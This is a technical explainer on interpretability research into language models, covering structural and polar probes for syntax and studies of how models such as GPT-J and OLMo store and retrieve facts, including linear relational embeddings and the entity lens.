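d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here h_i and h_j are the activations of words i and j at one layer. If b_1, …, b_k are the rows of B, we can write the same quantity as

d(i, j) = (b_1·h_i − b_1·h_j)² + … + (b_k·h_i − b_k·h_j)²

The formula adds up the squared differences between the two words' scores along k directions, one for each row of B. Only the multiplication by B is linear, and the squaring has no learned parameters.

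Training adjusts B to minimise

loss = sum over sentences of (1/n²) × sum over pairs of |tree distance − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

where n is the number of words in the sentence. Without the division by n², long sentences would dominate, since they contain many more pairs.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked consistently better than ordinary ones, and geometry gives a reason to expect this. If three words attach to the same verb, each is one step from the verb and two steps from the other two words. With ordinary distances, the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of the three, which no arrangement of points allows. Squared distances can reproduce any tree exactly. To do this, each link gets its own axis, the root sits at zero, and every other word sits one unit along the axis of each link between it and the root. For our sentence this gives *chase* (0, 0,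 0, 0), *mice* (1, 0, 0, 0), *cats* (0, 1, 0, 0), *cities* (0, 1, 1, 0) and *in* (0, 1, 1, 1). *In* and *mice* differ by one unit on all four axes, so their squared distance is 4, which matches the four links on the path from *in* through *cities*, *cats* and *chase* to *mice*.

A real probe matches the tree only approximately. Suppose it produced the invented distances in the last column.

| Pair | Words apart in the sentence | Steps in the tree | Probe distance |
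|---|---|---|---|
| in, cities | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| chase, mice | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| cats, cities | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| cats, chase | 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| cats, in | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| cities, chase | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| cats, mice | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
| in, chase | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| cities, mice | 2 | 3 | 2.9 |
| in, mice | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

We turn these numbers into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. We go down the list from the closest pair and accept each link unless it would close a loop. The first four rows connect all five words, and all four links are correct. The standard score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of true links recovered, ignoring labels and direction. Here it is 100%. Joining each word to the next one in the sentence would recover only two of the four links.

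Small errors can change the tree. If the distance between *cities* and *chase* were 1.3 instead of 1.7, the procedure would accept that link first and then reject the link between *cats* and *chase* because it would close a loop. The verb would be attached to the wrong noun and the score would drop to 75%, although the average error over the ten pairs would rise only from 0.28 to 0.32 steps.

Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix so that the squared length ‖Bh_i‖² matches a word's depth, the number of steps from the root. In a linked pair, the deeper word is the dependent. In the exact coordinates above, the squared lengths are 0 for *chase*, 1 for *cats* and *mice*, 2 for *cities* and 3 for *in*, which are the correct depths.

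### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and two sizes of BERT on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text.

| Source of the tree | Links recovered (%) | Root identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
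| Those vectors, passed through an untrained network | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

These scores are now of historical interest, but the baselines still matter. ELMo's first layer scored 17 points higher than an untrained network of the same size, so the probe could not learn to parse from just any informative vectors. The untrained network still beat the simple chain by 11 points, but Hewitt and Manning found that its trees mostly differed from the chain in simple ways.

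The probe also recovered the trees from few directions. Scores stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 rows, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions. The limit was about the same for all three models. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep neural network probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted a strict test of whether a single measure of distance on the activations reproduces the whole tree.

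Syntax is usually easiest to recover from the middle layers. In *Derivational Probing* (2025), the scores for BERT levelled off around the middle and did not fall afterwards, although they had in earlier work. This is probably because the probe's input at each layer was a weighted average of that layer and all the earlier ones, so it still included information that had faded from the later layers.

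A tree of this kind would help predict text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion post from Stanford NLP, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food, and a plausible next sentence depends on that. The post also shows four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe's distances on BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together, although the trees contained mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching *the* to a verb. These four sentences are only an illustration, and the probe handled intervening nouns less well in larger tests.

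### Reading the type of a link from its angle

In both "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", each noun is one step from the verb in the syntax tree, so a probe that measures only distance can't show who chases whom. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) address this with a polar probe, in which distance indicates whether two words are linked and angle indicates the link's type and direction.

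Take the difference s = h_i − h_j between the activations of two linked words. The probe's matrix turns it into Bs, an arrow from one word to the other. Training adds a second term to the structural loss:

angular loss = average over pairs of links of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when all subject links are parallel and at right angles to all object links. To label a new link, we compare its arrow with the average arrow of each type and choose the type with the largest cosine, ignoring the sign. The sign then gives the direction. Suppose the average arrows all run from the dependent word to its head, and that *chases* minus *cat* has a cosine of 0.9 with the average subject arrow and −0.2 with the average object arrow. The label is then "subject", and the positive sign makes *chases* the head. If we subtract in the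 other order, the cosine is −0.9, so the label stays the same and the sign again points to *chases*.

The two parts of the polar probe's loss cannot both reach zero when a head has several dependents of the same type. In "big red cat", both adjectives attach to *cat* with the same label. If both arrows were one unit long and pointed in the same direction, *big* and *red* would land on the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2, and the minimum spanning tree would link them to each other.

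Diego-Simón and colleagues trained polar probes on about 12,000 English sentences from the web and evaluated them on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They measured how well the cosine between two links separates pairs of the same type from pairs of different types. The polar probe reached an average AUROC of 95%, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 50% (chance level) for a polar probe on an untrained model.

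The raw activations scored 80% without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that words of the same part of speech have similar activations, so subtracting any noun's activation from any verb's gives roughly the same vector. If so, some of the polar probe's 95% must come from parts of speech, and its own contribution is better measured from 80% than from 50%. Still, subjects and objects are usually both nouns attached to a verb, and part of speech alone cannot distinguish them.

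The polar probe was better than the structural probe at labelling links, but not at finding them. At layer 16, the best layer in all three models, it got the link, label and direction right for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 60.6% in Mistral-7B and 62.9% in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, the probe worked best with an output of 128 numbers, far fewer than the activation contains.

### Nearby words, deep nesting and intervening nouns

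A probe can get a high average score on ordinary text by favouring words that are close together, because most syntactic links in English join nearby words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shortcuts in structural and polar probes trained on layer 16 of the same three models. The probes were scored on natural sentences, link by link, and on 80,000 generated sentences in which one feature could be varied at a time.

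The generated sentences followed three patterns, each nested one to three levels deep. The first put prepositional phrases between the subject and the verb ("The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"), the second put clauses inside clauses ("The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"), and the third added clauses at the end ("The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"). The researchers also wrote sentences with only adverbs between the subject and the verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", to separate the effect of distance from that of extra nouns.

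In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the distance grew, the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that learning labels as well as distances makes a probe rely less on word order.

Depth in the syntax tree also affected accuracy, separately from distance. In natural text, a trained probe recovered links ten levels below the root only about as well as raw activations did. In sentences with clauses added at the end, where subject and verb are always equally far apart, accuracy was lowest in the middle clauses. When depth and distance had opposing effects, distance mattered more. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, *fox* and *protects*, are next to each other, and the probes recovered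 that link more often than the outer ones.

A single prepositional phrase also caused errors, with wrong trees outnumbering correct ones. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to the nearby *cabinet* as well as to *keys*. Because a tree cannot contain a loop, linking the verb to both nouns rules out the correct link between the nouns. BERT-large, which processes the whole sentence at once, did somewhat better than the other two models.

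The probe did worse when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject. By contrast, a language model choosing a verb form is more likely to choose correctly when the two nouns match in number. The difference makes sense because when both nouns are singular, for example, the verb's form doesn't help identify its subject. The probe also made more errors when the verb form was ungrammatical.

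Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes' accuracy barely changed with a word's predictability, which they measured as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word. They infer that the probes should cope better with nonsense sentences than with long-range links. However, they also cite a 2021 study by Maudslay and Cotterell in which probes failed to generalise to Jabberwocky sentences, which keep English grammar but replace the words with invented ones. An unlikely word may be quite different from an invented one, because the model has learned a part of speech for the first but has to infer one for the second.

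Despite these failures, both probes recovered links in natural text far better than distances between raw activations did, and better than a baseline that links nearby words. The cause of the errors is unclear. The training data consist mostly of links between adjacent words, so the probe may have learned a bias toward such links that the model does not have. The model may also store distant links in a form that no linear map can extract, or may not represent them reliably at all. Training probes on long-range examples would help decide between these explanations, but Diego-Simón and colleagues leave that to future work.

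Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, found that the distance between linked words only partly explains how well probes recover the link. They scored each type of link separately in BERT-base and four other models. On average, the score dropped steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off, but types of link differed widely. The probes did best on nearly fixed combinations of function words, such as the auxiliary in a passive, and worst on links between whole clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency cannot explain this difference, since passive auxiliaries and such adverbial clauses are about equally common in the text.

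Two factors together predicted most of the variation in how well the probe recovered different types of relation. These were the typical distance between the linked words and the diversity of the syntactic heads, measured by how spread out their word vectors are. The probe did worse on relations with more varied heads. If a model represented "subject of" in the same way for every verb, the variety of verbs should make little difference. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore speak of limits to abstraction. They conjecture that attention heads are less able to connect a word to its syntactic head when the possible heads lie in many different directions.

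They also repeated the analysis on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, using a version trained on sentences whose words had been shuffled. None of the patterns appeared in this version, so they do not follow simply from which words tend to occur together.

### Structure that dependency trees leave out

A probe trained on dependency trees can only be scored against dependency trees. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used one to look for something else. They built 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

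- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the intended trees for all three questions, the pronoun is one step from *eat* or *ate*, so a probe that reproduced only tree distance should give the same value each time. In Chomsky's minimalist programme, however, the questions differ in their phases. A phase is a stretch of structure that later grammatical operations mostly cannot reach into once it is complete. Chen and Chin add their own assumption that a model represents words in the same phase as closer together. In their analysis, *he* and *ate* are in the same phase, but *him* and *to eat* are not.

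Structural probes were trained on 13 models from four families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and applied to the questions without further training. The pronoun and verb were closer together in "he ate" than in the baseline, "see him eat", and further apart in "him to eat". This held at most layers in all 13 models. The shifts were typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with baseline distances of about 2 to 3.

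Simpler explanations account for only some of these results. The extra word *to* could explain the greater distance in "him to eat", but not the smaller distance in "he ate". The choice of main verb cannot explain the difference between the two, because the difference remained when Chen and Chin used *expect* in both ("What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?"). Agreement is a stronger alternative explanation, since only "he ate" combines a subject pronoun with a past-tense verb.

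To deal with agreement, Chen and Chin used activation patching. They replaced the activation of the main verb with that of another verb, such as *expect* with *think*, and left the words of the question unchanged. If phases matter, inserting *think* should bring the pronoun and the later verb closer together and move *what* further from the pronoun, while inserting *expect* should do the reverse. All four shifts matched the predictions in 8 of the 13 models. In 11 models, at least one of the two replacements moved both pairs as predicted. The exceptions included Qwen-3-4B, where inserting the verb that takes a finite clause pushed the pronoun and verb apart by 0.35. Chen and Chin have no principled explanation of why some models differ.

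The patching result shows that the main verb's activation affects how the model represents the clause after it. It is weaker evidence for phases, because the activation of *think* may only encode that a full clause with its own subject is likely to follow, which is a property of the verb under any theory of grammar.

The interpretation also depends on the tree distances being equal. Chen and Chin checked them with an automatic parser, and the distance between pronoun and verb was constant in 98.8% of the sets. But they note a rival analysis of "expect him to eat", in which *him* attaches to *expect* and is therefore two steps from *eat*. "See him eat" allows the same analysis, while "he ate" does not. If the annotators of the training sentences followed this analysis, the probe would have learned a shorter distance for "he ate" than for the other two, and the bias toward nearby words could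 explain the extra distance for "him to eat". Checking how the training sentences treat such pronouns would resolve the question, but until then the case for structure beyond dependency trees is suggestive at best.

### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with higher probe scores make fewer grammatical mistakes, as they should if the scores measure how well a model has learned syntax. The tests covered 32 openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters, including relatives of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama.

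Grammatical performance was measured with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair differ minimally, and only one is acceptable. For example, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is acceptable, but "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina" is not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

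Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of syntactic probe on parsed newspaper text: the structural probe, the orthogonal probe and a head-word probe. The orthogonal probe, which Limisiewicz and Mareček proposed in 2021, rotates the activation and then stretches or shrinks each axis separately. It can express every set of distances that a full-size structural probe can, because any square matrix B amounts to a rotation, a stretching of the axes and another rotation (allowing for reflections), and the last rotation does not change distances. The head-word probe uses distances to pick each word's head from all the other words in the sentence, so it must also identify the direction of the link. Before training, the researchers subtracted each word's initial vector from its activation, so that the probes could rely less on recognising the word.

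Unlike the control tasks with random labels, a control probe predicted the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech, which is unrelated to sentence structure. It was meant to catch a confound, since a model with better activations in general might have both higher probe scores and better grammar, even if neither caused the other.

For each probe, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score on the acceptable sentences.

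| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model whose probe recovers 10 percentage points more of the links is expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the three slopes differs significantly from zero.

They then tested the 13 phenomena separately and corrected for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement (whether a word such as *herself* matches the noun it refers to) showed a significant relation, with p = 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the orthogonal one. These two probes are so similar that the second result hardly counts as independent confirmation. The control probe also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, a grammatical task where GloVe distances should be of little use. Agarwal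 and colleagues conclude that the anaphor result is probably spurious. Subject–verb agreement, where a tree should help most, showed no relation with any of the syntactic probes.

Whole-tree scores might be too coarse, since one critical link can decide a sentence pair. In the example about the prints, that link joins *prints* to *aggravate*. Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets of pairs, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions with a displaced object, and checked whether the structural probe found the critical link and whether the model got the pair right. In three sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40–60% of cases for most models. This match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe finds the link half the time, independently of the model's answer, the match rate is 50% however good the model is. Match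 rates around 50% are therefore roughly what we would expect if finding the link did little to predict whether the model would succeed.

The researchers found a similar result within each model when they compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs the model got right with those from pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores for the pairs they got right.

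These findings show that probe scores cannot be used to rank models by grammatical ability, but they do not rule out a relation between the two. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 across the 32 models. If we treat the models as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relation is still possible. Several models belong to the same family, so the true uncertainty is larger.

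The findings leave open the possibility that each model uses the tree that a probe can read from it, since models may differ in how easily a linear map can extract their trees. A strong correlation across models between probe scores and behavioural scores would not have established use either, because better training could improve both independently. The weak match on individual sentence pairs is stronger evidence against the view that models use these trees, because it compares the probe and the model on the same sentence. But a probe can miss a grammatical link that the model represents in another form, and a model can choose the right verb without the link, for instance from which words usually occur together.

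Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on any activations. They cite a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy, who edited activations according to syntactic probes and changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways, though not robustly across models or probes. Other researchers have removed part-of-speech information from BERT or altered the grammatical number of a subject inside a model. Such experiments test whether a model uses this information more directly than any comparison of scores does. Chen and Chin's patching experiment measured effects only on distances inside the model, so it does not show whether the output depends on those distances.

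## Facts about people, places and things

A model can work out a sentence's grammar from the sentence itself, but nothing in the words "Miles Davis plays the" indicates that the next word is *trumpet*. The model has to supply the instrument from its weights, the numbers learned in training that stay the same for every prompt. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. A linear probe reads activations, so it can find a fact only after some block has used the weights to write that fact into the residual stream. The weights may still hold a fact that a probe fails to find at one layer.

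### How a name gathers attributes

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each model, the study used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

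In one study, researchers took the activation of the last token of the subject's name at every layer and multiplied it by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into scores for the next token. They then counted how many of the 50 top-scoring tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included *Marvel*, *Avenger*, *armor* and *Stark*. The share of top tokens found in those paragraphs rose through the layers to almost 50%. The same test on the average of the name's input vectors gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so the network's layers add most of these attributes to the residual stream, a process researchers call enrichment. The measurement is rough in early layers because the model's output matrix is trained only for the final layer.

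To find the source of the attributes, Geva and colleagues zeroed the updates of ten consecutive blocks at the last token of the name. Zeroing early MLP blocks lowered the share of related tokens by about 88%, while zeroing attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%. The early MLP blocks therefore add most of the attributes, before the model has processed any words that follow the name.

The model still has to select one attribute. When the researchers stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, but at earlier layers, which suggests that the relation reaches the last token before the attribute does. In 68% of prompts, the final answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention block's update to the last token. That answer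 ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activation, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute.

Attention heads also store some facts. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly map a token of the subject's name to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes other heads that barely depend on the subject. They attend mainly to the words for the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers at once, which explains why wrong answers of the right kind, such as other capitals, often appear among a model's top predictions. Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

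### Deriving the linear relational embedding

Many layers of attention and nonlinear MLP blocks lie between the enriched subject and the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that, for many relations, a single affine map approximates all of these layers well. They call the map a linear relational embedding (LRE), a term from earlier work by Paccanaro and Hinton.

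Let s be the activation of the last token of the subject at some intermediate layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. For a prompt c that expresses the relation, the rest of the network computes some function o = F(s, c). Its Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives, whose entry in row i and column k gives the change in the i-th number of o per unit of change in the k-th number of s. Close to a known subject s₀,

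F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀)

which is an affine function of s. One subject gives a map that may hold only in its own neighbourhood, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight:

W = average of J_i

b = average of [F(s_i, c_i) − J_i s_i]

Each prompt c_i begins with the other seven examples, which makes the model more likely to answer in the intended way. The procedure differentiates the model's computation at eight points. Unlike a probe, it fits no parameters to labels, so it has no classifier that could learn the task by itself.

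The map turns out to be too flat. Moving from one country's activation to another's changes GPT-J's output for capitals about 4.2 times as much as W predicts, and for athletes' sports the factor is 2.5. Hernandez and colleagues suspect layer normalisation, which rescales vectors and so prevents changes in size from passing through. They correct for this with a constant β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J:

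LRE(s) = βWs + b

### One relation worked through

In this invented example, each activation and each output has only two numbers, and the output numbers are the scores for *trumpet* and *guitar*. W has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and b is (1, 2.5).

| Subject | Activation s | Ws | Ws + b | 2Ws + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 3.5): guitar | (5, 4.5): trumpet |
| Cat Stevens | (1, 3) | (−2, 3) | (−1, 5.5): guitar | (−3, 8.5): guitar |

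The constant b biases the map towards "guitar". Without scaling, the map gives "guitar" for both musicians, but with β = 2 the difference between the musicians is large enough to overcome the bias. In GPT-J, the average agreement between the map and the model over all relations rises from 43% at β = 1 to 59% at β = 2.25.

The first of two tests is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same top token. Hernandez and colleagues calculate it only on subjects for which the model gives the right answer.

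The test of causality uses the map in reverse. To make the model answer *guitar* for Miles Davis, we take the difference between the two outputs, (−3, 8.5) − (5, 4.5) = (−8, 4), and ask which change in the activation would produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Here W⁻¹ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so Δs = (−4, 4). We add this to Miles Davis's activation, which gives (−1, 5), and let the model finish its computation. The edit succeeds if the model's top token is now *guitar*. The step is twice (−2, 2), the actual difference between the two musicians' activations, because the formula leaves out β. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits need this larger step to work well.

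With real activations, W shrinks many directions almost to zero, so an exact inverse would greatly amplify the noise along them. The researchers therefore invert W only along its strongest directions, using 68 for capitals and 173 for chief executives.

### Results for 47 relations

Of the 47 relations, 26 are factual, such as capitals and company headquarters. The rest cover common sense, word forms and stereotypes. Hernandez and colleagues found robust LREs for 48% of the 47 relations. The table shows a selection of these relations for GPT-J.

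| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98 | 94 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92 | 99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58 | 98 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41 | 27 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36 | 68 |
| Person to father | 968 | 7 | 28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6 | 31 |

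The result for capitals held across four wordings, with faithfulness between 84% and 87%. However, each test covered only 16 of the 24 countries, because the other eight were used to build the map.

Average causality over all relations was 81%, far above average faithfulness. One likely reason is that the edit depends only on the difference between two outputs, so the constant b cancels out. A map with a poor b can then still give an edit in the right direction, as seems to happen for currencies. Causality was also higher because the researchers picked the layer and the number of directions that maximised it. They compared their edits with replacing the subject's whole activation with the target subject's, which should be the upper limit. For the relations they plotted, the two methods did about equally well.

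Applying the same method to the subject's input vector, before any enrichment, gave much lower faithfulness. Adding a constant vector to the enriched activation, as in the arithmetic that turns *king* into *queen*, also gave much lower faithfulness. The map works because the early layers have already placed the attribute in the activation, but extracting it still requires a full matrix.

The linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. For chief executives, none of them exceeded 6% faithfulness at any layer, although GPT-J named the right person for dozens of companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these sets of answers are too large to encode linearly at one layer, and that the model therefore uses a more complicated procedure across several layers.

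A good LRE can also recover a fact from the subject's activation when the context leads the model to output something else. The researchers wrote 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then leave the same sentence for GPT-J to complete. GPT-J's top token was the true answer in 2% of cases. When they applied the relation's LRE to the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

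### Facts that often appear together

A training corpus mentions France and Paris together far more often than a typical company and its chief executive. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined whether this explains why relations differ. They used GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the training data for these models is public. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject occurred together with its object. For OLMo, they searched the exact sequences of text used in training, about 2 trillion tokens. They also fitted LREs to eight snapshots of OLMo from different stages of training.

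A relation's causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often its subject-object pairs occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone. Average causality exceeded 90% once a relation's pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. It mattered little when in training a relation reached this threshold, and relations above it after 41 billion tokens tended to have good maps already.

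Stars and their constellations are an exception to the usual link between linearity and recall. OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but causality was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together just 21 times on average. The model can evidently recall rare facts without a single affine map that covers them, but how it does so is unknown.

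The link also lets researchers estimate how often names occur in a model's training data. A regression based on the quality of LREs predicted these counts for the names of objects, and about 70% of its predictions for relations it had not been trained on were within a factor of ten. A regression fitted on OLMo was this accurate for 65% of the objects in GPT-J, compared with 42% for a regression based on the probabilities of the model's answers. Individual estimates can be far off. *Princess Diana* occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, and the regression predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William but 131 when it was Prince Harry.

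These results are correlations, since Merullo and colleagues did not train a model on text with altered frequencies. Frequent pairs also tend to involve well-known subjects such as countries, for which there are few possible answers, and this could explain part of the effect.

### Predicting linearity without the relation

Alternatively, relations may differ in linear decodability mainly because their subjects' activations make some attributes more prominent than others. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. LREs matched the model's answer for 87.5% of country-capital pairs, but only 7.5% of person-father pairs.

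They designed a readout called the entity lens, a variant of the more general Jacobian lens. It uses the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a subject's name in the gap. For several reference subjects s_i of the same type, such as other countries, they compute the Jacobian J_i of the final vector with respect to the name's activation. The readout for a new subject is

EL(s) = average of J_i(s − s_i)

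which the output matrix turns into a ranking of all tokens. They then look up the rank of the answer that the model gives when it does receive the relation. No wording of the relation and no list of its answers enters the lens.

For a typical country, the capital ranked about 7th. A typical person's father ranked about 5,000th and a typical company's chief executive about 32,000th. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of the answer tokens, or left out all relations about one type of subject. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that an LRE works to the extent that the subject's activation already evokes the answer.

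The prominence of the particular answer seems to matter, and the total amount of enrichment is a poor predictor of faithfulness by comparison. The share of related tokens, which Geva and colleagues used to measure enrichment, had a negative or near-zero correlation with faithfulness in all seven models that Rohweder and colleagues examined.

Training frequency was a weaker predictor than the lens on OLMo-3-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.46 for subject and object together and 0.57 for the object alone. This does not directly contradict Merullo and colleagues, who measured causality instead of faithfulness and counted pairs within training sequences instead of within whole documents. Frequency and prominence may also be part of the same explanation, if frequent pairing in the training text makes an attribute prominent.

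The entity lens did less well on the other six models, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.69. On Qwen3-8B, the lens gave 0.66, while decoding the subject's activation directly with the output matrix gave 0.79. The lens gave only 0.34 with the original prompt. The researchers then added a line break before the name because they noticed that activations at the first position were unusually large. The general pattern holds in all seven models, but the strength of the correlation depends on choices that have little to do with facts, such as the format of the prompt.

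Rohweder and colleagues also tested which part of an LRE encodes the relation. An LRE is the sum of a constant, which they call the anchor, and a term that depends on the subject. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and combined the anchor for capitals with the subject term for largest cities. The intact LRE for capitals gave 12 correct answers, and the hybrid also gave 12 capitals. The anchor alone gave none. In the opposite combination, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. The anchor thus seems to select the kind of answer, while the subject term adds what is specific to the country. Similarly, in *Summing Up the Facts*, some heads promote a relation's possible answers whatever the subject is.

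### First tokens, short lists and mistaken identity

Both tests of an LRE compare only the first token of an answer, which can make a map look better than it is. In the relation between people and their universities, OLMo-3-7B answers "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map that always produced this token would score 59% without identifying any university. In 6 of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the distinct answers share their first token with another answer. This share is highest for mothers (61%), fathers (58%) and universities (45%).

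The problem was more extreme for years. The tokenizer treated the space before a year as a separate token, so LREs for presidents' birth and election years scored 100% because the map and the model both predicted a space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores were 74% and 79%. With the uncorrected scores, the correlation between the entity lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

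High faithfulness is weaker evidence of a detailed representation when a relation has few possible answers. A map needs very little information to choose correctly between two answers, so it can get the gender of a first name right even though names are hardly "known for" their gender. LREs for gender, and for the continent of a landmark, were more faithful than the lens predicted. LREs for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where hundreds of answers each fit about one subject, were less faithful than predicted.

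A probe or map may also receive an activation that represents the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top-ranked tokens included *Jewish*, *Israel* and *Holocaust*, which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top tokens were about machining, since CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. When an LRE fails on such a subject, the model may have resolved the name to a different entity from the one in the dataset, so the failure is weak evidence about how the model represents the relation.

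### Facts as a sum of attribute vectors

If early MLP blocks work like a lookup table, they need more parameters for every additional fact. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show that a transformer can instead store the facts in its subject vectors and use a small MLP to select among them.

The theoretical setting has N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different attribute, chosen at random from a shared list of N. In the construction, every attribute has a code of +1s and −1s. A subject's vector has one block for each relation, containing the code of the subject's attribute for that relation. One more slot is reserved for the number of the relation in the question.

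Take two relations, birthplace (number 1) and occupation (number 2), and codes of only two entries. A person whose birthplace has the code (1, −1) and whose occupation has the code (−1, −1) gets the vector (1, −1, −1, −1, 0). The vector for the relation "occupation" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), and attention adds the two to give (1, −1, −1, −1, 2). The MLP then computes a gate for each block ℓ from the relation's number j:

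gate = 2|j − ℓ|

and replaces every entry v in the block by

max(v − gate, 0) − max(−v − gate, 0)

For the occupation block, the gate is 0, so the entries don't change. For the birthplace block, the gate is 2, which is larger than any entry, so every entry becomes 0. Adding the blocks gives (−1, −1), the code for the occupation. Because the MLP contains no facts, the same MLP works for every subject.

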